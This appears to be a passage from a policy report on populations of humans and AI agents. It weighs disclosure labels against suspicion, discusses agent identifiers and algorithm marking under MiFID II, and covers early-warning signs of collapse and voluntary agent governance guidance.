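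Disclosure can make people cooperate less with bots, as in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, where cooperation fell by ten points. Han and colleagues add that if rules oblige AI systems to cooperate with every user, people may routinely exploit them. A labelled agent may therefore need to be able to stop cooperating with someone who takes advantage of it.

Secrecy has a price too, because people who suspect hidden machines may also distrust each other. Suppose a share s of interactions involve a machine, and labels reduce cooperation in those by ten points. Without labels, suspicion reduces cooperation in every interaction by x points. Labels then do less harm if

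x > 10s.

If machines take part in 20% of interactions, labels are better once suspicion lowers cooperation by more than two points. Researchers have measured the ten points in one game, but x is largely unknown. The comparison also assumes that people trust the labels, which they will not do if many operators ignore the law. Apart from cooperation, people may want to know whether they are confiding in a machine, even if knowing makes them less generous.

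Article 50 protects people, so it doesn't require a seller's agent to identify itself to a buyer's agent. An identifier could serve that purpose, perhaps by recording who operates the agent, which model it uses and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Aldridge notes that technical standards for agents' identity and payments already exist, but that none determines which agent gets a scarce resource. In the restaurant example, identifiers would let the booking site detect that several requests came from one diner's assistant, but the site would still need a rule for allocating tables.

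An operator can identify machines without announcing them to everyone, as stock exchanges do. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, trading firms must mark orders that come from algorithms and state which algorithm produced each one. The exchange and the regulator can see the marks, but the trader on the other side can't, so the marks don't cause a machine penalty. Similar marking elsewhere would not replace disclosure under Article 50 when an agent talks to a person, but it would help an operator discover that a thousand accounts belong to one company.

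Criminals can steal identifiers, a central register would reveal a great deal about people's private dealings, and covert agents won't carry identifiers. But if nearly all legitimate agents carried them, a platform could limit what unidentified software can do, much as Wikipedia blocks bots that lack approval.

### Can an operator see a collapse coming?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, or critical transition. Researchers call this warning sign critical slowing down. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that methods for monitoring complex systems could help predict such transitions in mixed populations.

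In the conformity model of De Marzo and colleagues, a large group of agents chooses between two opinions with no leaning towards either, and β measures how strongly each agent follows the majority. If β is below 1, the group stays near an even split, because a small lead that arises by chance shrinks at a rate of 1 − β per round (one decision per agent on average). If β is above 1, the group settles on one opinion.

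| β | Rounds until half of a small lead has gone | Correlation between one round and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 35 | 0.98 |

An operator doesn't need to know β to notice this. They could introduce a small disturbance and time the recovery, or check whether each round increasingly resembles the last. Chance swings also grow, and are more than twice as large at β = 0.9 as at β = 0.5. Since De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models conform more, an operator could watch for these signs as developers upgrade their agents.

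The method works only if the system approaches the change gradually. The petition in the earlier example showed no such warning signs before a single bot tipped it, and a large sale can crash a market just as abruptly.

Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before large crashes in major US and European share indices. They did find that prices had become more variable, but warned that this sign could produce false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem because crashes are rare. Suppose a crash happens once in 200 weeks, and an alarm goes off in 80% of the weeks before a crash and 5% of other weeks. About 12 of every 13 alarms would be false.

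Such an alarm could still justify a minor precaution, such as putting more staff on duty, but it would hardly justify a halt. Operators may do better to measure a known weakness directly. On 6 May 2010, for example, offers to buy E-minis shrank before the crash, which showed that the market could absorb much less selling than usual.

These methods all require a view of the whole population, which few organisations have. An exchange sees every order in its own market, and regulators can combine records from several markets. Anyone can inspect Wikipedia's edit history. A social media company sees all its accounts but may not know which are machines. An AI developer can see what its own models do through its service, but not what rivals' agents do or how people respond elsewhere. If two firms' agents negotiate by email, perhaps nobody sees both sides. Developers and platforms could share totals,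 such as how many agents made the same kind of purchase in an hour, without sharing private messages. They would have to agree on what to count, and competitors might use the figures to coordinate prices.

### Guidance for agents that meet other agents

The binding rules described here cover particular markets, suppliers or individual AI systems. The guidance on agents is mostly voluntary. In a governance framework published in January 2026, Singapore advised organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. In February the US standards institute, NIST, began an initiative to develop standards for secure agents that can work with each other. The Gradient Institute framework that the Australian AI Safety Institute released in August comes closest to addressing mixed populations, because it also covers other organisations' agents.

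A firm that follows this guidance can restrict its own agents and prepare for other agents to behave badly. It can't make a supplier reveal which model the supplier's agents use or how they behaved in tests, unless a contract requires it. Large customers may be able to insist on such a contract, but a person whose assistant meets a stranger's agent online has no comparable power.
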